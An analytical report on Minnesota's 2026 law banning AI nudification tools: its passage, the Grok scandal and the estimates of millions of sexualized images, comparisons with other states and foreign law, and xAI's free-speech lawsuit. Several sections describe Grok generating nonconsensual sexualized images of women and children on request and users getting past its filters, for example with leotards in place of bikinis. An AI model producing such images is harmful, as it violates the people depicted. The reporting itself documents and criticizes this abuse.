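
Meanwhile, the Senate commerce committee amended and approved Maye Quade's bill on April 16, 2026, a year after laying it over. The bill then needed special permission to proceed, apparently because a deadline for committee work had passed. FastDemocracy's *SF 1119*, a bill-tracking page, shows that the Senate granted this permission on April 21 by suspending one of its procedural resolutions.

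The House and Senate now had different versions of the ban ready. Following the Senate's usual procedure, its rules committee inserted the Senate's wording into the House bill on April 28 and dropped Senate File 1119, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1119*. If the Senate had passed that wording, the bill would have had to return to the House, and perhaps go to a conference committee like the one in which the proposal died in 2025.

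Maye Quade avoided this by moving to strike the rules committee's amendment when the bill reached the floor on April 29. The Senate agreed, so senators were then voting on the exact text the House had passed.

Sen. Michael Holmstrom, a Republican, proposed an amendment that would have made it a gross misdemeanor to intentionally nudify an image of another person while knowing, or having reason to know, that the person did not consent. It would have applied to users and covered conduct like that of the man who made the pictures of Kelley, Guistolise and Hurley, though not his past acts. The Senate rejected it 34 to 31, with Democrats against and Republicans in favor (Minnesota Senate, *Journal of the Senate*, 2026).

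The bill's sponsor voted against an amendment that would have made it a crime to nudify others. The journal does not record the reasons for the votes, but there was a strong practical reason to oppose it, since any amendment would have sent the bill back to the House with less than three weeks of the session left. Another argument against it was that the new crime would have applied to some children as well as to adults. Maye Quade had warned in 2025 that children were nudifying their classmates.

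Holmstrom's proposal did have the advantage that it would have made consent matter, which no other part of the bill did in any version that reached a floor vote. Companies' duties would have stayed the same, but the law would have distinguished a user who edited his own picture from one who secretly edited his neighbor's. Bills introduced in May to create a similar crime made no progress before the session ended.

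After rejecting the amendment, the Senate passed the bill 65 to 0. RAINN reports that survivors who had worked on the proposal since early 2025 watched the vote.

The journals of both chambers show that the House passed the bill on April 23 and the Senate completed passage on April 29. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office gives those dates in the legislative history section of its August brief against xAI, but elsewhere in the brief it says the legislature passed the law on May 4. The error slightly weakens the argument the state makes in that passage, that xAI waited too long to sue.

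### The signing

Walz announced on May 7 that he had signed the bill. He said in his statement that the bill made clear that using technology to create fake, nonconsensual intimate images was unacceptable. Hanson regretted that the legislature had not acted sooner, because the penalties would not apply to earlier violations.

On the same day, federal prosecutors announced that a former Minnesota school district employee had pleaded guilty in another case of manipulated photographs. He had photographed children while working as a lunch monitor, traffic guard and summer program assistant, then used AI to turn the photographs into pornography. CBS News reports that police found more than 690 altered images of at least 91 children. The handouts for the House commerce committee's February hearing had mentioned the prosecution.

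Prosecutors could charge him without the new state law because his victims were children, and federal law already made it a crime to produce such images of them. The investigation began when a cloud storage company reported his uploads. Hurley had brought the pictures of her to the police and the FBI, but she was an adult, and neither could bring a similar case.

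## Grok and the evidence of harm

At the end of December 2025, while the Minnesota bill was waiting for its second session, xAI, which also owns X, added an image-editing feature to Grok. People on X began using it to undress strangers in pictures. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) explains that users could alter online pictures of real people with a short written request, such as "put her in a bikini". Grok posted the result publicly on X, where the woman's family and employer could see it.

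Requests soared on December 31, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted from that day to January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Some of the women in the altered pictures were actresses, musicians or influencers, and others seemed to be ordinary users. "I didn't give you my permission," one woman posted on January 5, demanding that Grok delete a picture of her.

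Some of the requests were cruel as well as sexual. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Grok put a bikini on the body of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis on January 7. Grok also accepted a request to add a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor.

### What xAI restricted

Musk at first denied there was a problem, according to heise online's *Analyses*. On January 8, X limited Grok's image creation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of pictures but still let subscribers use the capability. On January 14, X announced that nobody could ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing any longer.

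Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. These usually leave the inner thigh bare, so many of the pictures would still count as nudified under the state's reading of House File 1606. The restriction did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual pictures in private. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material (CSAM), had found that people were using the app to create sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

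Apple and Google kept Grok in their app stores, although their rules forbid such apps and they had removed similar ones from other developers. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 28 women's groups and other advocacy organizations had asked the companies to act. Minnesota's law would probably not have forced the companies to act.

### The attorneys general's letter

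Britain, India and Malaysia opened investigations, as did California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and several countries temporarily banned Grok. On January 16, Bonta ordered xAI to stop the creation and distribution of these images (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026).

A week later, a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general, including Minnesota's, published a joint letter to xAI. They acknowledged that other AI platforms had similar problems, but said Grok "merits special attention", as quoted in Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. PhillyVoice reports that they accused xAI of encouraging the abuse "by design" because it had given its image models a "spicy mode" for explicit content.

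The attorneys general wanted xAI to prevent Grok from making nonconsensual intimate imagery, remove what was already online, and take stronger action against the users responsible. They also asked it to let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their pictures. According to *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, from the D.C. Attorney General's Office, xAI's recent measures appeared to have reduced the volume of such images, and the group wanted assurances that the measures would last.

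At the time, no Minnesota statute specifically required a company to stop its software from making such pictures of adults.

### The estimate of 3 million images

The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that studies online abuse. Musk sued it in 2023 over its research into hate speech on X. A court dismissed the lawsuit, and an appeal was pending when CCDH published its Grok study on January 22, 2026.

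CCDH analyzed a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted from December 29 to January 8, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH classified 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 percent, as sexualized. It judged that 101 of these, about 0.5 percent of the sample, probably showed children. Applying these percentages to all the images produced estimates of 3,002,712 sexualized images, including 23,338 of children. Over 11 days, that is an average of 190 sexualized images a minute, and one of a child every 41 seconds.

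CCDH counted an image as sexualized if it was photorealistic and showed any of the following:

- a person in a sexual position, angle or situation;
- a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing;
- sexual fluids.

An AI tool identified the sexualized images, but a CCDH spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* called the sample "manually reviewed". Both can be true if people checked the tool's decisions, but it is unclear how many they checked.

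Press accounts of the study give no margin of error, but the sample size is enough to calculate a rough one. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the main estimate has a sampling error of about 30,000 images in either direction. The estimate for children is based on only 101 pictures, so its range is proportionally much wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Classification errors could matter more. If one in 20 of the images labeled sexualized did not fit the definition, the total would be 150,000 too high. Children's ages are also hard to judge, because a reviewer has to guess them from an artificial picture.

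Two other analyses help check the result. Conger and her colleagues at *The New York Times* used one AI model to find women in Grok's pictures and another to judge whether the pictures were sexual, then reviewed a selection by hand. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates algorithms, published the other analysis, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

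| Analysis | Images examined | What the researchers counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |

These results are closer than they look, so the estimates of the general scale are fairly reliable. In the AI Forensics analysis, 81 percent of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, which means about 43 percent of all the images showed women in minimal attire. That is close to the 41 percent from which the newspaper estimated its total of 1.8 million. CCDH's total is higher partly because it included men and children and counted sexual poses as well as clothing.

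CCDH's figure of 23,000 for children is much less certain than its figure of 3 million. For its *Flash Report*, AI Forensics manually checked the pictures in which someone appeared to be 18 or younger and found 30 showing young women or girls in minimal attire. That is about 0.15 percent of the sample, less than a third of CCDH's share. At that rate, Grok's 4.6 million images would include roughly 7,000 such pictures, which would still be appalling. Neither result disproves the other, because the two groups used different definitions and AI Forensics published on January 5, before the surge was over.

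### Sexualized, nude and nudified

CCDH counted a woman in a bikini as sexualized, though most people would not call her nude. Such a picture would not necessarily be covered by Minnesota's law, which requires an identifiable person and an intimate part that the original image did not show. CCDH did not examine the requests behind the images, so it could not separate edited photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones.

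Some sexualized images clearly fall outside House File 1606. An image of an imaginary woman in lingerie shows no identifiable person. If Grok changes only the pose in a photo of a singer in a bikini, the result may show no new intimate part. The law also does not cover a picture that adds sexual fluid to the face of a fully dressed woman, though she may find it just as degrading.

In one example from CCDH's study, a user had Grok turn a child's "before-school selfie" into a picture of her in a bikini. A realistic edit of this kind would probably count as nudification under the state's broad reading of the law. CCDH found that the post was still on X on January 15, as were 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in its sample.

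The share of the 3 million images that would have broken Minnesota's law is unknown, and it depends heavily on how courts interpret "intimate part". If courts decide that images of people in ordinary swimwear do not qualify, the law would not cover many of the pictures that caused the outcry.

The written testimony that RAINN gave the House judiciary committee on March 26, which is part of RAINN's *Protect Victims*, included none of these qualifications. RAINN's Sandi Johnson attributed the 3 million "photorealistic sexualized images" to an AI tool on "a prominent social media site", without naming Grok or mentioning that the study counted swimwear. She introduced the figure as an example of what had happened to the Minnesota women, so a legislator could easily have taken it as a count of fake nudes made without consent.

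### Visits to nudification sites

RAINN also told House members that more than 24 million people had used nudification apps in a single month. The figure comes from Graphika, a social network analysis firm, which counted unique visitors to 34 providers in September 2023. Some visitors probably left without uploading a picture, so calling them all users slightly overstates the number. But the figure was also more than two years old. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's 2026 count of over 40 million monthly visitors suggests that traffic had grown, though that count covered many more sites.

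RAINN's other traffic figure was 200 million visits to 16 websites in the first half of 2024. It came from a lawsuit that San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, filed against nudification websites that August. It counts visits rather than people, so someone who opened a site every day would add about 180 to the total. It is good evidence that the sites were busy, but it does not measure how many pictures they made.

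RAINN's least reliable statistic was that 96 percent of manipulated images in 2023 were nonconsensual, sexually explicit images of women. RAINN cited a 2023 journal article, but the number probably originated in a 2019 count of online deepfake videos by the security company Deeptrace. Deeptrace counted only videos, and did so before most of today's nudification tools existed. The claim that fewer than half of the apps ask about consent is better supported, since it comes from the 20-site study by Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues.

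### Children, schools and reports to the national center

According to RAINN, one in eight teenagers personally knows someone under 18 who has been the target of fake nudes. The figure matches a survey published in 2025 by Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit. It does not mean that one in eight teenagers is a victim, because hundreds of students at a large school can know the same victim.

The handouts for the February 2026 hearing included accounts of nudification in schools, taken from an April 2024 *New York Times* article that relied on school and police reports. At one school, tenth-grade girls reported that boys in their class had used AI to make explicit pictures of them and were passing the pictures around. In other states, boys had nudified photographs of girls at events such as proms and shared the results in lunchrooms, on school buses and in group chats. These accounts don't establish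 how common such incidents are.

The handouts also included research by the Internet Watch Foundation on a guide written for child abusers. The guide's author recommended using nudified pictures for blackmail and claimed to have forced 13-year-old girls to send real intimate images this way. A fake can therefore lead to further abuse even if nobody has published it.

RAINN told legislators that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2023, and that no nudification platform had submitted any as of March 2024. The hearing materials also included a count of more than 440,000 reports of child pornography made with generative AI "through June 2025", a figure the Minnesota Attorney General's Office later repeated in court.

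The larger number covers the first six months of 2025 and includes every report the center classed as connected with generative AI, not just those about fake pictures. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had sent the vast majority of the AI-related reports for 2025, after finding suspected abuse material in data it had collected to train its models. Much of the rise from 4,700 therefore comes from Amazon searching its own data, and neither figure shows how many reports involved nudification.

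None of these statistics is specific to Minnesota. The local evidence was the three women's testimony about more than 80 victims and the prosecution of the school district employee. It had fewer weaknesses than the national numbers. Even without an exact national total, legislators could conclude that the tools were easy to find and that people were using them against women and children.

### xAI's account of its safeguards

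xAI maintains that it fights this abuse. In its appeal, as MPR News reports, it said that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against nudified or sexualized images of real people. Besides the 50,000 suspended accounts and more than 70,000 reports to the national center in 2026, it told the court that there had been 244 arrests.

In July 2026, xAI began suing users who it says got around its protections. One of them, from South Carolina, allegedly used Grok to make intimate pictures from real photographs of many adults and minors, according to Engadget's *xAI is challenging a new Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps*.

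These figures show that xAI acts against some users, but not how well its filters work. Measuring that would require knowing how many attempts the filters stopped and how many succeeded. The number of reports does not reveal this, because a report can concern either a request or a finished image. For the same reason, the state is wrong to treat the reports as a measure of the illegal images Grok produces.

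SpaceX, xAI's parent company, was less confident in the filing for its stock offering, where it warned investors that it "may not have insight into, or control over" how other people use its AI. Companies list many risks in such filings to protect themselves, so the warning is not an admission of any particular failure, but it does suggest that SpaceX expected some abuse to get past its safeguards.

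In July, NPR asked several chatbots to put a woman in a bikini. Google's and OpenAI's refused, and the free version of Grok displayed an error, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). All three companies had released image tools in 2025 that would do this. The tests suggest that companies can block simple requests when they choose to, but do not show what happens when a user persists.

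### Victims' lawsuits against xAI

On January 23, the day the attorneys general published their letter, a proposed class action in California accused xAI of failing to prevent thousands of nonconsensual deepfakes on X. The plaintiffs allege that the company knew of the danger to women and girls but chose to profit from it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

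Three Tennessee teenagers brought another class action in the same federal court. They say a man used xAI's technology to turn their photographs into CSAM, which he traded online for sexual images of other children. Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say* reports that the pictures are now in a national database, so the teenagers may receive notices for the rest of their lives whenever the pictures turn up in a criminal investigation.

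In July, two more plaintiffs joined the case. One, from Wyoming, says her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 explicit images and videos from a single photograph taken when she was about 11. According to the complaint, xAI sent the national center only one report about her, without any of the images or the stepfather's internet address, and did not provide the address even after officials asked several times. The company did not respond to NPR's request for comment. If the allegations are true, the number of reports xAI has filed is a poor measure of how useful they were.

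The state's August brief calls all five plaintiffs children, but the Wyoming woman is in her twenties. The images depict her as a child.

The July complaint also added a defendant, Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. The Tennessee plaintiffs now say the app on the man's phone relied on Stability's tools. Their case shows how hard it can be to determine which company's model produced a picture, even after the police have searched the phone. Stability says it takes safety seriously and has robust safeguards.

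The plaintiffs accuse the companies of producing CSAM, negligence, defective design, creating a public nuisance and benefiting from sex trafficking. Unlike House File 1606, a negligence claim requires proof that a company failed to take reasonable care. A British member of Parliament and two Arkansas families with daughters under 15 have also sued xAI. No court had ruled on whether xAI is liable when the state cited these claims in August.

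### How much Grok contributed to the law

In court, the state describes House File 1606 as a response to the "staggering amount" of CSAM that products like Grok Imagine generate. That description fits the lawsuit better than it fits the law's history. The first version followed the Minnesota women's case and dates from February 2025, nearly 11 months before the surge on X. The Senate's 2025 text already covered general-purpose image editors.

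The timing of the bill's return is only weak evidence that Grok played a larger role. The House acted on the bill on February 17, 2026, a few weeks after the scandal, for the first time since March 2025. But that was also the first day of the 2026 session, when supporters would have tried to revive the bill anyway.

The documents from the February hearing give little sign that Grok was the main concern. The House's official account of the hearing focuses on the three women and does not mention Grok. RAINN's letter to the committee does not mention it either. Mohamed (2026), endorsing the bill for the ACLU of Minnesota, also leaves it out and refers more generally to "the growing harm of AI generated images". The written testimony first referred to Grok in March, and only indirectly, when RAINN cited the CCDH study without naming the product.

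Grok probably made the bill more urgent and harder to oppose. Before January, a legislator might have thought of nudification as a problem on obscure websites. By the time of the hearings, millions of people had been able to see it happen on a major social network, and Minnesota's attorney general had signed a letter demanding that it stop. This may help explain the nearly unanimous votes, although the 2025 bill already had authors from both parties.

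The scandal more clearly affected whom the public expected the law to restrain. *House Passes Legislation Banning AI 'Nudification' Features* (2026), a Minnesota House of Representatives press release from the bill's chief author, Jessica Hanson, described the target as a "nudification AI feature", a phrase that fits a chatbot as well as a dedicated app. xAI, not the owner of a nudification site, sued to stop the law five days before it took effect.

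## In what sense it is the first US ban

Two days after xAI sued, Ellison called House File 1606 a "first-in-the-nation law" banning nudification technology, and most accounts of the law use a similar label. The label fits in the sense that Minnesota appears to be the first state to forbid companies from offering the capability at all, whatever the tool is for and whether or not the person in the picture agreed. Other states had already acted against fake nudes and against the companies behind the tools, and Texas had banned some of the tools themselves.

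### Laws against making and sharing fake nudes

In 2019, Virginia extended its law on sharing intimate images to cover fakes, and California let people shown in fake sexual performances sue. Minnesota passed its act on sexual deepfakes in 2023. By June 2026, 48 states had laws against nonconsensual deepfakes, AI-generated CSAM or both, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* (2026).

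House File 1606 applies even if nobody shares the picture, but that is not new either. In Texas, it is a crime to knowingly produce a deepfake that shows a person's intimate parts without that person's effective consent. The crime originally covered only videos, but the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 441* extended it to still images from September 1, 2025. A man who nudifies photographs and keeps them to himself commits no offense under Minnesota's deepfake laws, but in Texas he could go to jail for up to a year.

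### Texas

Texas passed three laws in 2025 that apply to the companies behind nudification tools, and all three were in force before the Minnesota Legislature voted on its ban.

S.B. 441 extends the crime and also lets the person depicted sue the owner of a "nudification application" for damages. The act defines the term as an AI application "primarily designed and marketed" for producing fake intimate images. The owner is liable if it "knows or recklessly disregards" that the person did not consent.

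The word "recklessly" makes this much easier to prove. If a site advertises undressing strangers and never asks about consent, a court could easily find that its owner disregarded the risk that a woman pictured had not consented. She would not have to prove that anyone at the company had seen her photograph.

A general image editor does not fit the definition of a nudification application, even if its users make many nudes with it. Its owner could still be liable under another part of the same section, which covers any website or app that recklessly facilitates the production of such images "in exchange for payment". This might include a chatbot that offers image editing only to paying subscribers. Unlike Minnesota's main prohibition, the section also covers companies that recklessly process the payments.

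S.B. 441 includes something close to the safe harbor that xAI wanted from Minnesota. An AI developer has a defense against prosecution if it forbids illegal deepfakes in its terms and has taken technological steps to prevent them, such as filtering pictures before users see them. The defense does not apply to lawsuits for damages, but a company could cite those steps as evidence that it was not reckless.

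The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 581* is closer to Minnesota's approach because it applies regardless of a tool's main purpose. It covers commercial entities that offer the public a tool for creating "artificial sexual material harmful to minors". This phrase refers to sexual material that minors should not see, and the recognizable person shown in it may be an adult.

A company that offers such a tool must verify that its users are at least 18. It must also ensure that anyone whose likeness goes into the material is an adult who has consented to the use of their face and body. The act does not mention what the company knew, so on a literal reading, a site that lets a man make a pornographic picture of his neighbor without her consent breaks the rule even if nobody at the company had heard of her.

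But H.B. 581 still allows a company's site to make sexual images of real people if it checks ages and obtains consent. A company can also avoid both duties by forbidding the images in its terms and taking affirmative steps to limit them.

The penalties are also oddly drafted. A court can impose up to $10,000 for each day that a company violates the age verification requirements, and up to $250,000 more if minors gain access to sexual material as a result. The legislature added the consent rule to the list of penalized violations, but each amount depends on a failure to verify ages or on keeping users' identifying information. A company that checked ages but ignored consent could argue that none of the amounts applied to it.

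The third law is the most serious challenge to Minnesota's claim to be first. The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) has, since January 1, 2026, prohibited anyone from developing or distributing an AI system "with the sole intent" of producing CSAM or deepfakes that violate the state's criminal law. This is a statewide ban on certain nudification tools, and it took effect seven months before Minnesota's.

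The Texas ban is narrow, though. The developer of an app that undresses people but also puts their faces on party invitations can deny that nudification was the sole intent. Even the owner of a site that only undresses people might argue that it makes pictures of consenting adults, which the criminal law does not forbid. That argument would be hard to win, because Texas recognizes consent only if the person depicted signed a written agreement, and few nudification sites are likely to have such agreements.

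The procedure also favors companies. The Texas attorney general must give 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the company fixes the problem by then and documents what it did. A company is not liable when another person uses its system in a way the chapter prohibits, and the owner of a nudification site could claim this defense for every customer. The people depicted cannot sue under the chapter.

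### California and the San Francisco lawsuit

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, applies to a "deepfake pornography service", meaning a website, app or other service whose "primary purpose" is to create fake sexually explicit images. The law presumes that the operator knew the person depicted had not consented, unless the operator produces that person's express written consent. A notice telling users to obtain consent is no defense.

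The claim still formally requires disclosure of the picture, but the law treats anyone who runs such a service as having created and intentionally disclosed the images it makes. A woman therefore does not have to show that the customer sent her picture to anyone.

The law goes further than Minnesota's in dealing with companies that keep the services running, such as web hosts. If a prosecutor or a person depicted sends such a company evidence that it is supporting an illegal service, the company has 30 days to stop. If it doesn't, the law presumes that it helped with the violation.

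California's law also avoids several of the hard cases in House File 1606. It defines nudity as visible genitals, pubic area, anus, or adult female nipple or areola, so a shirtless male politician or a colleague in running shorts does not count as nude. It also exempts material of legitimate public concern and works of political or newsworthy value. However, its rule for dedicated services does not stop a general image editor from nudifying pictures, because that is not the editor's primary purpose.

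The California and Texas laws of 2025 may not have been the first to make operators liable. In the last section of California's act, the legislature declared that the act's coverage of these services merely clarifies "existing law", meaning the civil claim for fake sexual performances. That opinion about an older statute does not bind the courts, but if it is right, operators in California had already been liable for years.

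San Francisco had already used a similar theory in August 2024, when City Attorney David Chiu sued the owners of 16 nudification websites. RAINN's figure of 200 million visits comes from that case. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024) lists alleged violations of laws on deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography, and of California's Unfair Competition Law. The last is a general consumer statute that lets public lawyers sue over any unlawful business practice. It does not mention nudification, but a company can violate it by breaking another law in the course of business.

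The first defendant to settle, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and never again operate a site that creates nonconsensual deepfake pornography. *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2025) adds that some domain registrars had helped take sites down. By February 2026, two of the eight defendants served had settled and 11 sites had closed, at least in California, Chiu said in an interview with Mantzarlis (*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026). He expected to win by default against at least three more defendants and was still trying to serve another.

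The lawsuit shows that a city could act against nudification sites without a law like Minnesota's. It is weaker evidence that the older laws forbid the tools, because a defendant who settles or never appears in court does not test the city's legal theory. Even after an injunction against one company, another can open a similar site until somebody sues it. Chiu said that "we need more people to take responsibility" for stopping the trade.

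### How Minnesota's law differs

The table compares rules for companies that offer the tools. It leaves out penalties for users and duties to remove posted pictures.

| Law | Who is liable | Is knowledge needed? | Does consent matter? | Is sharing needed? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas S.B. 441 | Owner of an AI app primarily designed and marketed for fake intimate images | Knowledge or reckless disregard of the lack of consent | Yes | No | Damages, with no fixed civil penalty |
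| Texas H.B. 581 | Commercial entity offering a tool for artificial sexual material, unless it forbids and limits such material | Not mentioned | Yes; the person must also be an adult | No | $10,000 a day, plus $250,000 if minors gain access |
| Texas chapter 552 | Anyone who develops or distributes an AI system solely to make illegal deepfakes or CSAM | Sole intent | Yes, for adults | No | $200,000 per violation that cannot be cured; $40,000 a day if it continues |
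| California A.B. 621 | Operator of a service whose primary purpose is fake sexually explicit images | Presumed, unless the operator has written consent | Yes | Presumed | $50,000 per malicious violation, or $25,000 otherwise, plus damages |
| Minnesota H.F. 1606 | Owner or controller of any tool that can nudify, unless it requires technical skill | No | No | No | $500,000 per access, download or use, plus damages |

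Unlike Minnesota's law, the Texas and California laws each let a company keep a nudification feature if it meets certain conditions, such as obtaining written consent or building the feature into a product with a different main purpose.

This matters most for general-purpose products. Minnesota's law covers Grok, but California's rule for deepfake pornography services and Texas's sole-intent ban do not, since people also use Grok to write, search and edit ordinary pictures. It would matter less to victims of a dedicated site, who could sue its operator in any of the three states. California also sets a minimum award of $1,500, which they could receive without proving a loss.

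Minnesota's law is simpler to apply because it makes no exception for consent, but this means it also covers a woman who edits her own photograph. The Texas and California laws do not cover her, but that makes them more complicated and gives companies more ways to avoid them.

### Who uses the "first" label

Walz described the law more cautiously than many of the people who reported on it. CBS News called Minnesota the first state to enact a law prohibiting access to nudification technology, but in the statement it quoted, Walz said only that the law put Minnesota "at the forefront of addressing the harms of AI".

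The Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge denies X.AI's attempt to stop Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) calls the law a "first-in-the-nation AI nudification ban". That unqualified phrase overlooks the Texas ban on systems built solely for illegal deepfakes. Before the signing, RAINN predicted that Minnesota would be the first state to take "this step" against the making of fake intimate images. This is fair if the step is a duty on every company whose tool can make the images, but Texas was earlier if it means any law against creating them.

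News organizations also differed in how they described the law as a first. An Associated Press story on ABC News, *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026), described Minnesota as the first state to try to outlaw technology that lets people make fake nudes of real people. It said other laws "typically" penalize users rather than toolmakers, which allows for the exceptions in Texas and California. The 19th's *Minnesota passes the nation’s first ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) went further, calling the bill the country's "first attempt" to ban websites or apps that promote digital undressing. This claim is the hardest to defend, because Texas had already made such an attempt and California had made it risky to run a dedicated site without written consent.

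MultiState summarizes the claim best. It describes Minnesota as the first state to ban the technology "outright" and acknowledges that Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at operators.

Nobody prominent seems to have disputed Minnesota's claim directly. The nearest rival claim dates from 2025, when the governor of Texas signed two of that state's bills and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, described one of them, H.B. 581, as the first US law "to hold the platform operator liable". Its *Bills Strengthening Protections Against AI-Created Intimate Deepfakes Now Law* presents H.B. 581 as a law about deepfakes of minors, although the law also protects adults who did not consent. Both claims can be true, since Texas made some operators liable but let them continue under certain conditions, and Minnesota later passed a law without that allowance.

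On August 4, MPR News' *Despite lawsuit, Minnesota's nudification law is in effect* (2026) called Minnesota the first state with an "active ban". That description has been out of date since October 2, when the appeals court halted enforcement.

### Pennsylvania's proposal

Pennsylvania was the clearest example of a state following Minnesota's lead. In June 2026, Sen. Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican, was proposing a bill to completely ban the distribution of nudification apps. "I do not believe that there's any legitimate use for these apps," she said in the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *‘Nudification’ apps have states ‘scrambling’ to hold big tech accountable* (2026).

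A local case shows why the wording of such a bill would matter. A high school student in Radnor Township used an app to make and share nude images of five girls in his class. The app's advertising promoted turning still photographs into videos and did not mention nudity. A law limited to apps marketed for nudification might not cover it, but Minnesota's would if the images looked real and took no particular skill to make.

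Katie Paul, director of the Tech Transparency Project, which investigates technology companies, wanted Pennsylvania to go further than Minnesota. She argued that Minnesota's law focuses on the apps rather than the stores that supply them, even though the stores' own policies forbid such apps. The criticism is fair, because the main rule of House File 1606 hardly fits an app store. Pennycuick described her plan as a ban on distribution, which could cover the stores if the final wording included them.

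### The EU and UK measures

The European Union's ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, four months after Minnesota's took effect. It is part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company that offers a general-purpose system with reasonable safeguards against these images does not violate the ban just because one user gets past the safeguards. Under Minnesota's law, neither consent nor safeguards are a defense.

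The AI Act also caps fines for a prohibited practice at €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could have to pay up to €70 million. In Minnesota, the maximum penalty increases with every use of the tool, with no cap on the total. The AI Act leaves enforcement to public authorities, while Minnesota also lets the person depicted sue.

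The United Kingdom relies more on criminal law. In December 2025, its government announced plans to make it a crime to create or supply a nudification tool, which could mean prison for the people responsible as well as a financial penalty for their company. Since February 2026, it has also been an offense in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. A user there who nudifies a photograph of a colleague can face prosecution even if nobody else sees the result. The Minnesota Senate rejected a similar crime when it voted down Holmstrom's amendment.

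### A version of the claim that is true

Minnesota appears to be the first US state to have enacted a law forbidding anyone who owns or controls a tool to let people nudify pictures with it, regardless of the tool's main purpose, the operator's knowledge or the subject's consent. The law exempts tools that require substantial technical skill to use that way. Calling it "the first US ban on nudification" is too broad, even with "statewide" added, because an earlier Texas law bans systems built solely for illegal deepfakes throughout that state.

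## The free-speech challenge and the court rulings

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general on July 27, 2026. In *X.AI v. Ellison*, the company calls House File 1606 an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech and the tools of visual expression," according to CBS News. No other state appears to have passed a ban this broad, so the courts had no close precedent.

xAI argues that making images is a form of speech, and that the law restricts it because of what the images show, so a court must apply its most demanding test. It adds that the law covers too much lawful speech and that narrower laws would protect victims. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office disputes each of these claims except that images can be speech, and no court has yet ruled on any of them.

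### Whose speech the law restricts

The First Amendment protects pictures as well as words, and it protects both the people who make them and the people who receive them. Jeff Kosseff told MPR News that AI makes it hard to say whose rights are at stake, because the company, the person who types the request and the person who sees the result may each have a claim. He guessed that courts would weigh all three, but expected clear guidance to take years.

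The state answers that only the users could have a claim. It argues that offering a tool to the public does not express an idea, so xAI is not speaking when Grok Imagine carries out a request. xAI relies on cases such as *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a state tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. A state can therefore violate the First Amendment by burdening the materials of speech. The state points out that the company that sued in that case was a newspaper, not an ink maker.

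xAI may not need to win this point, because it can try to rely on its users' rights. Ordinarily, a plaintiff can sue over someone else's rights only if it has suffered an injury itself, has a close relationship with that person, and can show that something hinders the person from suing. The overbreadth rule relaxes these requirements. A company can use it to challenge a law on behalf of others if their speech is at the heart of its own injury and its interests are consistent with theirs.

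The state contends that xAI can hardly represent its users in court because its interests conflict with theirs. The company's terms forbid nudifying real people, and it suspends and even sues people who do it.

This reply works only for the images that xAI forbids. The law also seems to cover images that xAI defends as lawful, such as a bare-chested politician, and for those images xAI and the user want the same thing. The state cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida case about a teenager's death, because the judge treated a chatbot app as a product. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but her ruling is unhelpful to the state because she let Character Technologies raise its users' First Amendment rights.

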